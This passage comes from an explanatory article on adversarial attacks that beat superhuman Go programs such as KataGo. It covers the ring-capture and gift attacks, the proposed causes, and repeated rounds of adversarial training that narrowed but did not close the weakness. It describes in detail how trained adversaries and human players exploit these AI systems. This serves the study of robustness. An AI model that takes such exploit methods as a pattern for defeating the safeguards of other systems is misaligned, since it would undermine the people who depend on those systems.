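A  K  A  .  K  A
A  K  A  A  K  A
A  K  K  K  K  A
.  A  A  A  A  .
```

KataGo's ring of twelve stones has one liberty left, the empty point inside it. If KataGo moves next, it can play there and capture the three stones inside, which gives the ring more liberties. If the adversary moves next, it plays there and captures all twelve. In real games the rings are much larger, and the outcome is often settled several moves before the capture.

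Kellin Pelrine, an expert Go player on the team, analysed a typical game. The adversary opened badly, so KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at over 90% before move 10. The adversary began the small group at move 20 and started to surround the ring at move 74, which took more than 100 moves. KataGo could have saved the ring and won easily until move 189, but it played elsewhere. Pelrine thought a person with a few months' experience might have found the saving moves. In games like this one, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

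The researchers raised the victim's search step by step during training, up to 131,072 visits per move. The table gives the results against the unpatched KataGo. The adversary used only 600 visits per move.

| Attack | KataGo's search visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Share of KataGo's training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | No search | 99.9% | 0.13% |
| Cyclic | No search | 100% | 14% |
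| Cyclic | 4,096 | 97.3% | 14% |
| Cyclic | 1 million | 82% | 14% |
| Cyclic | 10 million | 72% | 14% |

The last two win rates come from 50 games each, so the true rate at 10 million visits could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. The team estimates that KataGo is already superhuman at 128 visits and far stronger than any person at 4,096, so the objection about weak victims doesn't apply here. The doubt about search doesn't apply either, because 4,096 visits is more than KataGo uses in training. The 14% is about 2,223 GPU-days, which is a lot of compute, but much of it went to the victim's searches, and the adversary played fewer than 2% as many training games as KataGo had.

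More search helps the victim. The researchers took ten games that KataGo had lost using 1,600 visits and went back to its last chance to win in each. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But adversaries that had trained against deeper searches set longer traps. The average distance from the last chance to the capture was 6.4 moves against a victim with little search and 8.4 against one with 10 million visits. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost at 1 million visits, it still chose the losing move every time with a billion visits. Even 10 million visits take more than an hour per move on good home hardware.

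Strange play alone didn't explain the wins either. The team wrote simple programs that played strangely, such as one that plays random moves near the edge and one that mirrors its opponent. The edge program won 45% of its games as White against KataGo without search, but none of these programs did well once KataGo had 4 visits of search.

### Who can beat the adversary, and who else the attack beats

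The adversaries are bad at Go. Tony Wang, a novice player on the team, beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points. He beat the pass adversary by more than 250 points in both of their games, according to *Human games*, a page by FAR AI, the research organisation where several of the team worked. The cyclic adversary played over 2,300 games against the public on the Go server KGS, which ranked it at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. It was at some disadvantage in these games because its search predicted its human opponents' moves as if they were KataGo.

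The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and almost any regular player beats the adversary. Wang and colleagues think this challenges the idea that Go becomes more transitive as players improve. I don't think it refutes the spinning-top hypothesis, which allows a weak player to beat a particular strong player.

The adversary's strategy depends almost entirely on one capture. In the sample games at 10 million visits listed in FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary wins by 89.5 to 167.5 points when the capture works and loses by 127.5 and 282.5 points when the capture fails.

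Without further training, the same adversary won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but the adversary was still using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves.

Pelrine studied the adversary's games and then got much further playing without a computer's help. He set up a group for the program to surround, enclosed the ring of stones the program formed around it, and made sure he could capture the ring before the program defended it. He also held enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team and the strongest program then available on KGS. In the one game he lost, he captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win.

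Pelrine also won after giving the same program nine handicap stones, meaning nine extra moves at the start. A professional with that advantage would beat almost anyone. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, and FAR AI reports that he won 6 of 9 games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. The adversary's 6.1% win rate against Leela Zero therefore greatly understates how vulnerable that program is to the plan. Others have since used the plan against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. It would not have worked in these games if the adversary had merely memorised a sequence of moves that happened to confuse one network.

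### A separate attack on AlphaZero

Timbers and colleagues had meanwhile attacked a DeepMind reproduction of AlphaZero with much the same method, including a search that uses the victim's own network to predict the victim's moves. When they trained directly against a victim using 800 visits per move, their adversary won about 20% of games. They report win rates of around 90% with a curriculum that started with a victim using a single visit and raised the number in stages to 800. Wang and colleagues read the published curves as showing win rates of 90% against the program without search and 65% against it at 800 visits.

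Nobody has tested this victim against people. Wang and colleagues estimate its strength from comparisons with other programs, placing it between the level of the world's top 300 players and slightly above the best. The result against it is weaker evidence about superhuman play than the KataGo result, but it shows that the problem isn't confined to KataGo's code or to one team's experiments.

The same experiments show that a stronger program can be easier to exploit. Timbers and colleagues trained two versions of the program that learned to forecast results in different ways. One version won about 77% of the games between them. In training without a curriculum, the adversary won about 40% of its games against that stronger version and about 20% against the weaker one.

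### What the wins prove

The win rates give a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and each player takes each colour equally often, perfect play against perfect play averages 0. The adversary's 97.3% win rate against KataGo at 4,096 visits gives it an average of 0.973 − 0.027 = 0.946, so KataGo's exploitability at that setting is at least about 0.946 out of a maximum of 1. At 10 million visits, the 72% win rate gives a lower bound of about 0.44.

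Some exploitable weakness was expected, since nobody can play Go perfectly. The result shows that this one could be found with a practical amount of computation and was simple enough for a person to learn. If self-play reliably removed the weaknesses that are easiest to exploit, a plan that a strong amateur can carry out unaided should not still work after more than 50 million training games. KataGo had also been in public use since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of no one who had exploited either weakness before. The result doesn't show how many other such plans exist, or whether strong programs for other games have similar weaknesses.

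The attacks don't show why KataGo plays these positions badly. For the pass attack, Wang and colleagues conjecture that the games were very unlike those in KataGo's self-play, but they don't count how often similar positions came up in training. Rings are rare in normal play, which fits the same explanation.

There are also slight signs of forgetting. As the adversary got better at beating late versions of KataGo, it began to lose more often to a very early one. After studying the games, Pelrine thought the early version didn't see the traps either, but made many unnecessary defensive moves, as beginners do, and some of them happened to save its stones.

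The most specific clue comes from pairs of positions that differ by a stone or two, which breaks the ring in one of them without changing the best move or the fate of any group. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently, so the ring itself evidently misleads the network. That could be because rings were rare in KataGo's training or because, as its developer David Wu suspects, the network counts the same liberties more than once as information travels around the ring.

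## Was missing experience the cause of the Go failures?

David Wu attributes KataGo's mistakes in ring positions partly to its training games and partly to its network. He explained this most fully in 2023, in comments on a LessWrong post, *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. His argument starts with how the convolutional network KataGo used passes information across the board. In each of the network's layers, a point receives information mostly from the points next to it, so information about the far side of a large group has to pass through many layers to reach it.

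### A counting rule that fails on loops

To judge whether a group is in danger, the network needs something like a count of the group's liberties. A simple method is to pass running totals along the connected stones. Suppose one stone receives a total of three from the east and one from the west, and touches one empty point. The network then passes four to the west and two to the east, and correctly counts 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 liberties for the whole group.

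This works for any group whose stones form a line or a branching tree, because every running total starts at an end. A ring has no ends, so a total can keep circling and count the same liberties again. In the miniature ring shown earlier, KataGo's twelve stones had a single liberty. A total that travels clockwise returns to its starting point after twelve steps with a count of one, then reaches two after 24 steps and three after 36. (This assumes the rule counts the liberty once per lap, although two stones touch it.) The group is one move from capture, but a player relying on the count would think there was time to play elsewhere.

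Wu expects no trouble with very small loops, such as the stones around a single empty point, because a few layers can cover the whole shape and such loops come up constantly. To count correctly around a large loop, the network would have to track which points it had already counted. That takes more capacity and is harder to learn, and ordinary games rarely require it. In a forum thread titled *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu estimates that the simple rule works on more than 99.9% of the data from natural games. Even on a loop, the rule is often right by luck, because the group would have survived anyway.

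The network could make the same mistake with eyes. An eye is an empty space that a group encloses, and a group with two eyes is safe from capture. If the network counts one eye twice while going round a ring, it will treat a group that can die as permanently safe. In a comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a study of Leela Zero, Wu recommends looking for this error first. Two eyes make a group safe whatever surrounds it, whereas the value of extra liberties depends on the neighbouring groups.

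The best evidence for Wu's account is that breaking the ring changes the network's judgement, as in the paired positions described earlier. Wu reports that this happens even if the stones inside remain surrounded, and regardless of whether the ring's liberties lie mostly inside or outside it. He found the same misjudgement in four independently trained programs, but he hasn't traced the counting rule inside any network. He is more than 70% confident that the general picture, convolution plus scarce data, is right.

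In a later Go Magic interview, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu describes another shortcut that fails on loops. Players usually treat an eye as false, meaning it won't keep the group alive, if the opponent controls at least two of its four diagonal points. In a looped group, two eyes that look false by this test can both be real. Go players call this shape a two-headed dragon, and people misjudge it too until someone explains it. This shortcut doesn't depend on convolution, so a different kind of network could learn it just as easily.

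### How rare were the rings?

Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur naturally in less than 0.1% of games. He infers this from human professional play, where a notable case comes up only every few years, rather than from a count of KataGo's games.

Of KataGo's roughly 50 million training games, 0.1% would be 50,000 and 0.01% would be 5,000. If the share with rings was near either figure, KataGo had encountered rings many times, but too seldom for them to influence what the network learned. People usually grasp the idea of a ring from a handful of examples.

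After the attack became known, KataGo's developers began starting a few tenths of a percent of its self-play games from positions with rings already on the board. Within two months, the network's predictions had changed dramatically in many such positions and were still improving. Wu infers that rings must previously have appeared in a much smaller share of games, since otherwise the network would have learned this already. This is reasonable, though indirect, evidence that rings were rare in self-play. It is weaker evidence that their rarity caused the failures, since extra practice can help with other faults too.

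### Taking convolution away

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested the other half of Wu's explanation by replacing KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can pass information between any two points on the board in a single layer. Wu had said beforehand that he had no idea whether a transformer would do better.

The researchers trained the 16-layer transformer for 563 GPU-days, using a method similar to KataGo's. It learned only from games that transformers had played against themselves. Earlier Go transformers had learned from human games or from the games of convolutional programs, and could have picked up the fault from them. FAR AI estimates in *Vision transformer*, its page on the experiment, that with 32,768 search visits per move the program was about as strong as the best professionals. It also won two of three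 games against professionals.

The original ring-building adversary won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. After fine-tuning against the transformer, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer at 65,536 visits by building a ring. The transformer even misjudged rings on 11×11 boards, where they can't be very large.

So a program can have this weakness without convolution, and the convolutional version of Wu's counting rule can't be the whole explanation. A transformer might still learn a similar shortcut, because it can relate distant points directly but must still compute which stones are connected. KataGo's network wasn't purely local either. Wu told Go Magic that one of his first changes was to let it gather information from the whole board within a single layer.

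Tseng and colleagues say self-play is a likely remaining cause, since a program that only plays copies of itself may have little incentive to explore. They also say the cause could be deep learning more generally, and they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the failures. KataGo has since released its own transformer network, according to AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, which gives researchers another one to attack.

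### Same games, different networks

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares two networks that differ only in architecture, both trained on the same million games by strong human players. The first is a plain convolutional network of ten blocks, and the second, ResTNet, is a hybrid in which three of the ten blocks are transformer blocks.

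The researchers then took 24 positions in which the ring-building adversary had already set up its pattern against KataGo. Each network played 30 games against the adversary from each position, or 720 games per network. The plain network lost 70.44% of its games and the hybrid lost 23.91%.

They also tested how well both networks predicted who would own the stones in question at the end of the game. A network that is confidently wrong about everything has an average squared error of 4 on this test, and one that always predicts "undecided" has an error of 1. The plain network's error was 2.58, so it was often confidently wrong. The hybrid's was 1.07, which is much better but still no improvement, on average, over always predicting "undecided".

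Since the training games were the same, the choice of network clearly affects how badly a program handles rings. But the 23.91% figure probably understates the hybrid's weakness, because nobody retrained the adversary against it. The pure transformer also looked fairly safe until its adversary had some training against it.

The plain network learned only from human games, yet it also misjudged the rings, so self-play isn't necessary for this weakness. Large rings are rare in human games too, so the result fits an explanation based on rarity in the training data better than one based on self-play.

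Ju and colleagues found a similar gap with ladders, a pattern in which one player chases a group diagonally across the board. They froze both networks and trained a small added component to predict from each whether the group would escape. It got 59.15% of ladders right with the plain network and 80.01% with the hybrid, counting unsure answers as wrong. Ladders are common, since the researchers collected more than 1.6 million from human games, so a network can apparently have plenty of experience of a pattern and still represent it poorly.

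### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues also found a weakness that doesn't involve rings. They trained an adversary against a December 2023 version of KataGo, whose training had included ring positions. The adversary used about 6% as much compute as the victim and won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits per move. They estimate that KataGo is superhuman at 64 or more visits per move.

The attack depends on a rule called superko, which forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. The adversary first leaves a group that looks dead but has one eye and room for a second. KataGo has a single stone in that space and needlessly adds another beside it. The adversary captures both stones with one move. Superko stops KataGo from recapturing the capturing stone, because that would restore the board to its position before KataGo added the second stone. The adversary then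 uses its next turn to make the second eye, which saves the group.

FAR AI's *Positional adversarial training* describes a game in which KataGo rated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. At move 206 it began offering pairs of stones as gifts, which did no harm at first. At move 263 the adversary made an eye at the top of the board, which made further gifts there dangerous. Gifts at moves 344 and 366 then put KataGo behind, and it lost by 10.5 points.

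KataGo had trained under superko rules, and its network receives an input that marks which moves they forbid. But Wu found that the network's raw predictions in these positions didn't change when he switched to a different version of the rule. His best guess is that the network overgeneralises. The shape comes up fairly often in ordinary games, but usually with a different order of moves, so that superko doesn't apply and giving up the stones is harmless. The rule changes the correct move in only a tiny fraction of positions.

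KataGo's network had plenty of practice with the shape, so counting how often it appears in the training games would not reveal the problem. From that practice, the network learned the wrong lesson for the few cases where superko matters. Only a count of the exact combination, the shape with superko in force and a group's life at stake, would show that something was missing. Whether experience was missing therefore depends partly on how narrowly the situation is defined.

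KataGo can also avoid the gift more easily by searching, because the problem appears within two or three moves, whereas a ring can take much longer to collapse. Pelrine won with a gift when KataGo used one visit per move, but he failed several times at 256 and 512 visits because KataGo never offered the stones.

### Changing what the program practises

If missing experience caused the failures, adding that experience to the same program's training should fix them, and leaving it out again should bring them back. Two cases come close to testing this.

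The "flying dagger" is a long and complicated opening sequence in one corner of the board that many Go programs used to misplay. KataGo's developers dealt with it by training on positions they constructed by hand. Tseng and colleagues trained their transformer without those positions. When Ryan Li, a 4-dan professional, played the flying dagger against it, the transformer made several mistakes in the corner and lost. Li agreed to avoid the sequence in a rematch, which the transformer won by four points.

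The weakness seems to have returned when the special positions were left out of training. But this is one game, and the transformer differed from KataGo in its network and overall strength as well as its training. On move 11 of the rematch, the transformer itself gave Li the chance to start the flying dagger, and he declined. A program that steers towards an opening has probably met it in self-play, so the transformer may instead have lacked practice with particular continuations, or an accurate judgement of where they lead.

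The other case is Igo Hatsuyoron 120, a problem from a Japanese collection of 1713 that many consider the hardest Go problem ever composed. It involves unusual shapes and fights between huge groups in which a single liberty can decide the result. Go programs, including KataGo, failed almost completely on it. Wu took a strong KataGo network and trained it for another week on 28 GPUs, as he described on the blog of the trading firm Jane Street. About 70% of the self-play games started from the problem or from positions that can arise from it, and the rest were ordinary games. The program received no information about which moves people thought were best.

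By the end of the week, KataGo had rediscovered most of the surprising moves that people had found over the years. One of the strangest appeared only in the last few days. KataGo also suggested new moves that would change the result from a Black win by three points to a White win by one or two. It still made errors in some variations, but it was the first program with a good grasp of the problem.

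This shows that the same network could learn the position once it had practised it. Lack of capacity was evidently not what had held KataGo back. The experiment wasn't a clean comparison, though. Wu also changed how the program selected its training data, and there was no second copy that spent the same week on ordinary games. Many of the starting positions came from human analysis, so people had already pointed the program towards the parts worth exploring. Nor did anyone test whether the week's training helped with other strange positions. (The original failure wasn't a hole in the strict sense, since an opponent has no realistic way of steering a normal game into a composed problem.)

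KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net* is a similar case. It trained for several months on 9×9 games that started from many diverse positions, and it is much stronger on that board than KataGo's main networks. Some of the gain must come from months of training on one board size.

### When practice may not be enough

More practice helps only if the network can learn the pattern. *Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) studies Nim, a game where learning the pattern seems to be the main difficulty. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A short calculation gives perfect play. The player writes the heap sizes in binary, one under another, and counts the ones in each column. If every column has an even number of ones, the player to move will lose against correct play. Otherwise that player can win by making every column even.

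For example, heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 are 0001, 0011, 0101, 0111 and 1001 in binary. The columns contain one, two, two and five ones. The first and last counts are odd, so the player to move can win by removing the whole heap of nine.

Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim with five, six and seven heaps. In the latest version of their paper, the network correctly identifies who is winning in 90% of positions with five heaps and just over 60% with six. With seven heaps it is right about 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing, even though that game has only 645,120 positions.

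Zhou and Riis blame parity (whether a number is odd or even), which is hard for neural networks to learn. In Nim, you have no indication of who is winning if one heap is hidden, whereas part of a Go board usually gives you some. Self-play makes parity harder to learn because weak players often win early games from losing positions, so the network trains on wrong answers. In earlier work, Zhou and Riis found that even a modest share of wrong answers can reduce parity learning to guesswork.

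Rarity may still play some part, because for six and seven heaps Zhou and Riis tested the network on randomly chosen positions, including some that self-play may seldom have reached. They also distinguish a champion, who wins from the normal starting position, from an expert, who plays correctly from every position. A champion can not know how to play large parts of a game without having a hole, as long as no opponent can force play into those parts.

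Go isn't an impartial game, and this kind of parity matters much less in it. Zhou and Riis's chess examples suggest that search can often compensate for the network's mistakes in such games. They gave Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, a chess position built to work like Nim. The network put 50.4% of its probability on a losing pawn move, but the search corrected the mistake after looking at only a few positions. The Nim results show that self-play can fail for reasons other than missing experience, but they don't show that KataGo failed for such a reason.

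### The missing experiment

There is good evidence that rarity is part of the cause of the ring failures. Rings seldom occur in natural play, and the network's evaluations changed quickly once its training included more of them. But none of these studies counted rings in KataGo's original training games. Convolution isn't necessary for the failure, although the network's design affects how severe it is. The evidence for wrong generalisation is clearest in the gift attack, but it is also part of Wu's explanation of the rings, in which a rule that works for ordinary groups gives the wrong answer on a loop. Rarity and wrong generalisation are compatible explanations, because a network has to generalise to situations it seldom encounters, and it does so badly with rings and gifts.

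None of these studies changes only the mix of training games and then measures how well a new adversary performs. Researchers could do this by training five copies of one network with the same learning rule, compute and number of games. Four copies might start 0%, 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% of their games, respectively, from positions containing rings. The fifth would start 1% of its games from equally strange positions without rings. The researchers would count the rings in every copy's games, then train a new adversary against each copy with equal compute.

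If rarity is the main cause, the adversaries' win rates should fall as the share of rings rises, and the fifth copy should stay vulnerable. If a new adversary still wins easily when the share is 1%, the way the network generalises matters more than rarity. Repeating the test with a transformer and a hybrid would show whether some designs need less practice.

At the scale of the existing experiments, this would take roughly 14,000 GPU-days, nearly as much compute as KataGo's own training. That estimate covers five copies of the transformer and five adversaries that each take as much compute as the original ring-building one. A smaller board might reduce the total, since the transformer evaluates rings incorrectly even on an 11×11 board.

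## Does training on a discovered hole close it?

KataGo's developers and Tseng's team each tried a more practical version of this experiment by adding the ring attack to KataGo's training. Tseng's team then trained new adversaries against the resulting programs. Beating the original adversary is an easy test because that adversary plays much the same way every game. The hole includes the whole class of ring positions, so if training has closed it, the program should also withstand adversaries trained to find variants of the attack.

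Tseng and colleagues measure robustness by what such an adversary costs. For a victim $\pi$, they define training-compute robustness at level $p$ as

$$R_p(\pi)=\min\{\,C(\mu) : \mu \text{ beats } \pi \text{ in at least a share } 1-p \text{ of games}\,\}$$

where $C(\mu)$ is the compute needed to train adversary $\mu$, which may use no more computation per move than the victim. Nobody can try every way of training an adversary, so the true minimum is unknown. Each successful attack sets an upper limit on it, and a cheaper attack may lower that limit later.

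They also propose a test that doesn't depend on compute, in which an all-knowing observer can hand the victim's decision to a person of ordinary skill at any point in the game. If that person would reliably turn a loss into a win, the program isn't "human-robust". None of the defended programs passes. In a ring attack, an amateur would capture the stones inside the ring while there was still time.

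### Starting games from ring positions

In December 2022, David Wu added to KataGo's main training run a set of hand-written positions in which a ring attack was already under way. KataGo began 0.08% of its self-play games from one of these positions and played on as usual. As people on Go servers found other arrangements that fooled the program, the developers added those too, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

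Starting the game with the attack already under way exposes the copies to attacks they wrongly rate as hopeless and wouldn't try themselves. The adversary never plays in these games. KataGo's *Experimental Neural Nets* used the same technique on a larger scale, drawing 5% to 10% of their starting or "hint" positions from human games and other outside data.

The defence takes very little compute. Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo's run used about 18,400 GPU-days between December 2022 and May 2024. If 0.3% of that went to games from ring positions, the defence used about 55 GPU-days, compared with 2,223 for the original attack.

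Adversarial training also worked against the original adversary, though it took several hundred million steps. *Early adversarial training*, a FAR AI page, reports that this adversary won 118 of 2,000 games (5.9%) against the May 2023 network playing without search, down from 100% before the patch.

### New attacks on the patched networks

The researchers then continued training the adversary's network against a patched KataGo, again raising the victim's search in steps. Because this was fine-tuning, the adversary didn't have to learn Go and the ring plan again. The table shows the original attack and the three that followed. The adversary used 600 visits per move in each.

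| KataGo network | Added training for the adversary | Adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate against deeper search |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the patch | 2,223 GPU-days, from scratch | 97% | 72% at 10 million visits |
| May 2023 | 1,155 GPU-days | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 visits |
| December 2023 | 1,098 GPU-days | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits |
| May 2024 | 293 GPU-days | 75% | 56% at 65,536 visits |

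The May 2023 adversary continued training from the original one, and the two later adversaries each continued from the May 2023 one. The 17.5% comes from only 40 games.

The two later networks had more than twice as much practice with rings as the May 2023 network, yet they lost more often, so there is no sign in these figures that the hole was closing. The losses don't prove that the practice made KataGo worse, because the later networks also had a different design and the team had changed its training settings.

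The new adversaries all used rings, with differences that a person would consider minor. The May 2023 adversary moved the ring from the corner to the middle of one side. The next one built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, and the last one made the ring bigger.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from the December and gift attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the December adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then found the attack in the last row of the table with only 293 GPU-days of fine-tuning.

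That last attack also won 35% of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, though it never trained against that network. The adversary built for that network won only 27%. So the December network already had this weakness, and the December adversary had not found it. Tseng and colleagues guess that the December adversary had learned a narrow pattern that was hard to improve, and that its gradual curriculum also slowed its progress. If so, the compute needed to find an attack depends partly on luck, and one attack that took a lot of compute is poor evidence that a program has become robust.

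People can use the new variants too. *Positional adversarial training* reports that Pelrine copied the December attack and beat the December network at 512 visits, after more than 20 failed attempts. He disguised his last threat against the ring as an ordinary gain by choosing a move that also captured a valuable part of the group. With the bigger ring, he beat the same network at 4,096 visits after two failed attempts.

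### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers patched weaknesses as people reported them. Tseng and colleagues automated the process. They started with the 2022 KataGo network and the original ring adversary, then repeated two steps nine times.

In the defence step, the victim trained against a frozen copy of the latest adversary in 18% of its games and against itself in the rest, to preserve its ordinary skill. The step ended when the victim's win rate against the adversary stopped rising. In the attack step, the adversary trained against the new victim until it won most games at a chosen number of visits or used up its budget. This method exposed the victim to the attack in a far larger share of its games than KataGo's own run did, and it used the real attacker instead of positions written by hand.

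In every defence step, the victim quickly learned to beat the adversary it was training on, winning more than 95% of games at 256 visits, though rarely 100%. It did not forget how to beat earlier adversaries, because its training data still contained games from all the earlier rounds. With 16 or more visits, the last victim typically beat all of those adversaries.

It still lost to the adversary from the ninth attack step in 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. This adversary could also beat every earlier victim, even at high visit counts. The attack worked against other victims much better than the defence worked against new attacks.

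The adversaries in rounds 5, 6 and 8 did rather badly, so anyone who had stopped at one of those rounds might have concluded that the victim was nearly safe. But the ninth adversary later beat the victims from those rounds too, so Tseng and colleagues think the earlier adversaries had got stuck in training.

An outsider wouldn't necessarily start from the adversaries that the victim had trained on, so the team also trained a new adversary. It started from an early version of the original adversary that hadn't yet learned to build rings, and it never played the eight intermediate victims. It won 81% of games against the last victim at 512 visits, with less than 5% of the compute used to train that victim. It again learned to build a ring, this time a long one, while leaving many of its own stones open to immediate capture. It needed less training to become effective against a victim using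 256 visits than the original adversary had needed against the undefended KataGo.

A second new adversary, described in *Iterated adversarial training*, won 91.5% of games at 512 visits. It opens by passing several times, and a standard KataGo setting stops the victim from passing in reply, which would win the game immediately. Changing that setting defeats this adversary, but the researchers expect they would have found a different one if they had trained with the setting changed.

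The defence also seems to have weakened the network's play. The last victim lost 66% of its games to the undefended 2022 network it had started from, with both sides using 4,096 visits.

### Cheap to defend, dear to search

Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to withstand them. Not counting the original adversary, the attacks took about 5,100 GPU-days, or roughly 570 per round. At that ratio, each round of defence took about 32 GPU-days. Part of the difference arises because games are slow to play when the victim searches deeply.

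A defender has to find an attack and then train against it, but an attacker needs only one variant that the defender hasn't covered.

The number of rounds of defence needed to cover every variant of ring fight depends on how many variants each round covers. Rings vary in size, in whether they contain a big eye, a small eye or none, in whether the stones inside are alive, dead or undecided, and in how many liberties the surrounding groups have. Suppose six such features matter and each has three possible values, which gives $3^6 = 729$ kinds of ring fight. If each round covered only one kind, covering them all at 570 GPU-days per attack would take about 415,000 GPU-days, or 19 times what Tseng and colleagues estimate for KataGo's whole training up to June 2022. If each round covered 50 kinds, 15 rounds would be enough, using about 40% of KataGo's training compute.

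These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Tseng and colleagues recommend finding attacks with less computation and getting the victim to learn more from each one. The first might be done, for instance, by disturbing the victim's internal signals during training instead of searching for a complete game that beats it. The second matters because KataGo's network apparently learns a few of the 729 kinds at a time, while a person told to watch the liberties of a ring can apply that advice to all of them at once.

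### Signs of progress

The defences did make some attacks harder. Against the last victim of the nine rounds, the two new adversaries won only 4% and 5% of games at 4,096 visits, and more training had stopped helping. The ninth-round adversary did better, but its training had cost 7,337 GPU-days in all, more than three times as much as the original attack. (Some of that went on fighting earlier victims, so a direct attack might be cheaper.)

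The same trend is harder to see in KataGo's main run. The 2023 adversaries were much weaker against deep search, which suggested that few variants still worked well. But the May 2024 attack won 56% of games at 65,536 visits, after less added training than any of the others.

More search also helps less than it should. A program with plenty of search easily beats a copy of itself limited to 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues found that a defended victim needed more search to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat such a copy, even though those adversaries play badly everywhere except around the ring.

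On balance, training on the attack narrowed the hole but didn't close it. Tseng and colleagues think a Go program might become fully robust if it trained on a large enough collection of attacks, but nine rounds of training were too few to test this.

### KataGo since 2024

The published attacks don't appear to have targeted any KataGo network newer than May 2024, so how well KataGo resists them now is largely unknown. The project began releasing a larger type of network that same month, but Tseng and colleagues didn't test it because they would have had to adapt their attack software first. KataGo's training site lists a still larger network, used for self-play since April 2026. The site also lists more than 95 million training games in the main run, with about 133,000 added in a typical recent week. If 0.3% of games still start from ring positions, that is about 400 a week.

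KataGo's software release *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (May 2026) included experimental code for training transformers, but the playing program couldn't yet run them. The project has since released a transformer network. Tseng's team trained its own transformer, which was vulnerable to rings, but it had far less training than KataGo's networks and none on ring positions, so it's weak evidence of how KataGo's transformer would do.

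Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by other means in July 2026, winning a three-game match 2–1 with a two-stone handicap. The Hong Kong newspaper 信報 reported in *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) that he had five hours for the deciding game while KataGo had 20 seconds per move, and that he won by 11.5 points without a major fight in the middle of the board.

羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Guangzhou newspaper report, explains how Shin won the second game. The handicap was worth about 17 points, and he planned to protect that lead. He opened with the flying dagger, the sequence that Tseng's transformer had misplayed against Ryan Li. He wanted to settle a large part of the board early and leave KataGo less room to catch up. He won by 4.5 points.

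Ordinary play with a head start is evidence about how strong KataGo is under those conditions, not about whether it has a hole. In his ring games, by contrast, Pelrine could give a version of KataGo a nine-stone head start and still win.

### Why patching was easier in poker

Libratus, a program for two-player no-limit hold'em, patched its strategy while its opponents were still probing it for weaknesses. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built it at Carnegie Mellon and describe it in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (2018). In January 2017 it played 120,000 hands against four leading professionals over 20 days and won decisively.

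Like the older poker programs, Libratus had a basic strategy computed with a form of CFR on a simplified game. Early in a hand, it matched unfamiliar bets to sizes it knew, but in the later betting rounds it could compute a new strategy that included the actual bet. Matching bets left a possible hole in the early rounds, which the professionals could look for by betting unusual amounts.

Overnight, a part of the program called the self-improver picked out amounts that the professionals had bet often and that were far from any size in the simplified game. It computed a strategy for the missing branch that followed each one and added it to the basic strategy for the next day.

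Suppose the simplified game allows bets of 100 and 200, and the professionals keep betting 150, which is 50 away from either size. After Libratus adds 150, a bet of 140 is only 10 away from a size in the game. One patch therefore helps against a whole range of similar bets, because the right reply usually changes gradually with the size of the bet. But a patch for one ring shape apparently gives much less protection against the next.

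A missing bet size is also easy to detect, because the program can compare the amount with its list whether or not it loses the hand. KataGo has no similar way to flag a ring position as unfamiliar, and it keeps predicting a win until it is too late to recover. Developers only learn what to add after someone beats KataGo or traces where its play went wrong.

Libratus's repair was also more thorough, because CFR accounts for every reply within the part of the game it is solving, including replies the professionals had never tried. KataGo learns only from the games it plays from a ring position. Adding a branch to Libratus also doesn't change its stored strategy for other situations, whereas KataGo's skills all share one network, so training one can damage another.

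The comparison is limited, partly because adding bet sizes doesn't help when a program wrongly treats different hands as the same, which was the larger fault in the two Hyperborean programs that Lisý and Bowling tested. Four people playing for 20 days are also a much weaker test than an adversary trained on millions of games. The players' opponent also changed between days, so a bet that worked one day might get a better response the next.

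The Go adversaries could play a frozen victim any number of times. Tseng and colleagues suggest instead letting the victim keep learning while an attacker searches for a way to beat it. That could protect a program that runs only on its developer's servers, but it would do little for KataGo, because anyone can download a version and practise against it in private.

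## Do leagues and populations find the holes before outsiders do?

Tseng's team set one adversary at a time against a victim that had finished its ordinary training. Developers can also give a program varied opponents while it is still learning, hoping they will find its holes before outsiders do. These opponents may be older versions of the program, or they may include exploiters trained only to beat it.

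### The one-on-one Dota 2 bot

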